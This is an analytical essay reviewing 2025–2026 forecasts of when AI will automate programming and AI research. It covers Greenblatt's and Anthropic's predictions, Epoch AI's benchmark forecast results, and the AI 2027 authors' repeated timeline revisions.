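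Anthropic made a bolder forecast in the same month, in recommendations to the US government. It expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at around 6% and proposed judging the forecast wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

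To allow an earlier check, he worked out which milestones should come first if Anthropic was right. By September 2026, research engineers would be about five times as fast as without AI, and by December AI would do virtually all research engineering. Whether the September milestone was met depends on the measure. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves 12 times as productive in the autumn, while Kwa's estimate from the spring was 2.5. The December milestone looks unlikely to be met, because METR found people still directing the research in October.

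Greenblatt's forecasts for 2026 now look too cautious. Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In April, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working 1.6 times as fast, but that AI progress overall was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He reasoned that the overall gain was smaller because engineering is only part of the research labour, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms are only part of progress.

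METR's October estimate implies that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. If both estimates are right, AI's contribution grew from 15–20% to 70% in six months, doubling roughly every three months. But METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt probably underestimated the speed-up, though the actual speed-up is still known only from estimates.

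A larger group of forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with results at the end of 2025. The first two rows show the programming-related tests.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
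| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3. The organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after releasing it, so some forecasters seem to have worked from the older ones. The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld. They missed by more on revenue, predicting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the result was $30.4 billion.

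People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted these benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what an AI with a high score can do, so a good record of predicting benchmarks doesn't show that someone can predict when full automation will happen.

### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

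The best-known forecast of AI-driven research is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might automate programming and then AI research. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

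AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the group's own scenario and estimates that events have moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The grade depends a lot on the method of averaging. Averaging categories of predictions gives 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions is 84%. For the time horizon, the grade also depends on the forecast used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

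A critic quoted in Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres. By the authors' own estimate, AI's uplift to research had reached only 17% of what they predicted. The objection is serious because the scenario's later events depend on that uplift. One reply is that revenue, a better sign of practical value, has since overtaken the scenario's projection.

As these results came in, the authors changed their dates repeatedly. Their December 2025 model gave May 2031 as its representative date for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence (reported in 一色, 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows two authors' own medians for the automated coder.

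| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both medians moved about two years earlier in under eight months. Part of the first move came from data, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's new suite, new models and a shorter estimate of the doubling time. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change of judgment alone brings the automated coder about six months closer.

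In August the authors added a method that doesn't use the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. If *d* is its doubling time, then

months to an automated coder = *d* × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is uplift minus 1. The gain must therefore grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. If today's uplift is 1.3 instead, the date becomes February 2029. If today's uplift is 2 but the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after an adjustment for Mythos Preview, the date becomes November 2027. The inputs are the weakest part of the projection, since nobody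 has measured current uplift well.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because he chose the inputs for all three, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast again in November, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers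 than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the simulations in their main model that reproduce the acceleration of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027. But those simulations are unlikely ones in which automation moves very fast, so the early date partly results from selecting them. The dates are later if the simulations must also reproduce an acceleration of 1.2 in May. The authors haven't determined why the model failed. Most of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, so if that information exaggerates AI's effect, most of the dates will be too early.

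### The present range

The August forecasts are the most specific about programming. Their median dates for an automated coder are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland allows for a much longer delay than Kokotajlo, with a 90th percentile of 2070 compared with April 2030.

Forecasts of wider automation span more than twenty years. In February 2026 Kwa published a simpler, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model, in which, according to METR's summary, AI does 99% of AI research around 2032. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil both gave dates in November. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at general forecasting.

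| Forecaster | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best people without AI | 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | about 2032 |
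| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |

These forecasts are for different events, so averaging their dates would be meaningless. Kwa's 2032 and Erdil's 2040 are compatible, since AI could automate AI research years before it automated everything else. The panel was asked about a demanding event, because AI lagging in a single occupation would be enough to delay it. The panel's dates also assume that the event happens this century. Patel's 2030 forecast still conflicts with the panel's, because an AI that matched the best experts in every field would already outperform nearly all professionals, even in the occupations where AI had lagged.

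The dates also rest on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that METR's estimate is roughly right and that the acceleration continues. Earlier in the year, Patel had put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, which matters for AI research only if the ability carries over to work that is harder to check. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Epoch AI says that he and Lifland disagree partly about how much can be learned from benchmarks, so rapid progress on METR's tasks would not necessarily change Erdil's dates.

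The age of the forecasts also matters, because Kwa published before Mythos Preview existed and the panel answered before METR investigated Anthropic. Either might give earlier dates today. The forecast for 2027 will be the first to be tested, and it will have failed if AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of that year. That failure would count against the forecast's assumptions, but it would be almost no help in judging whether 2032, 2040 or 2050 is closer to the truth.
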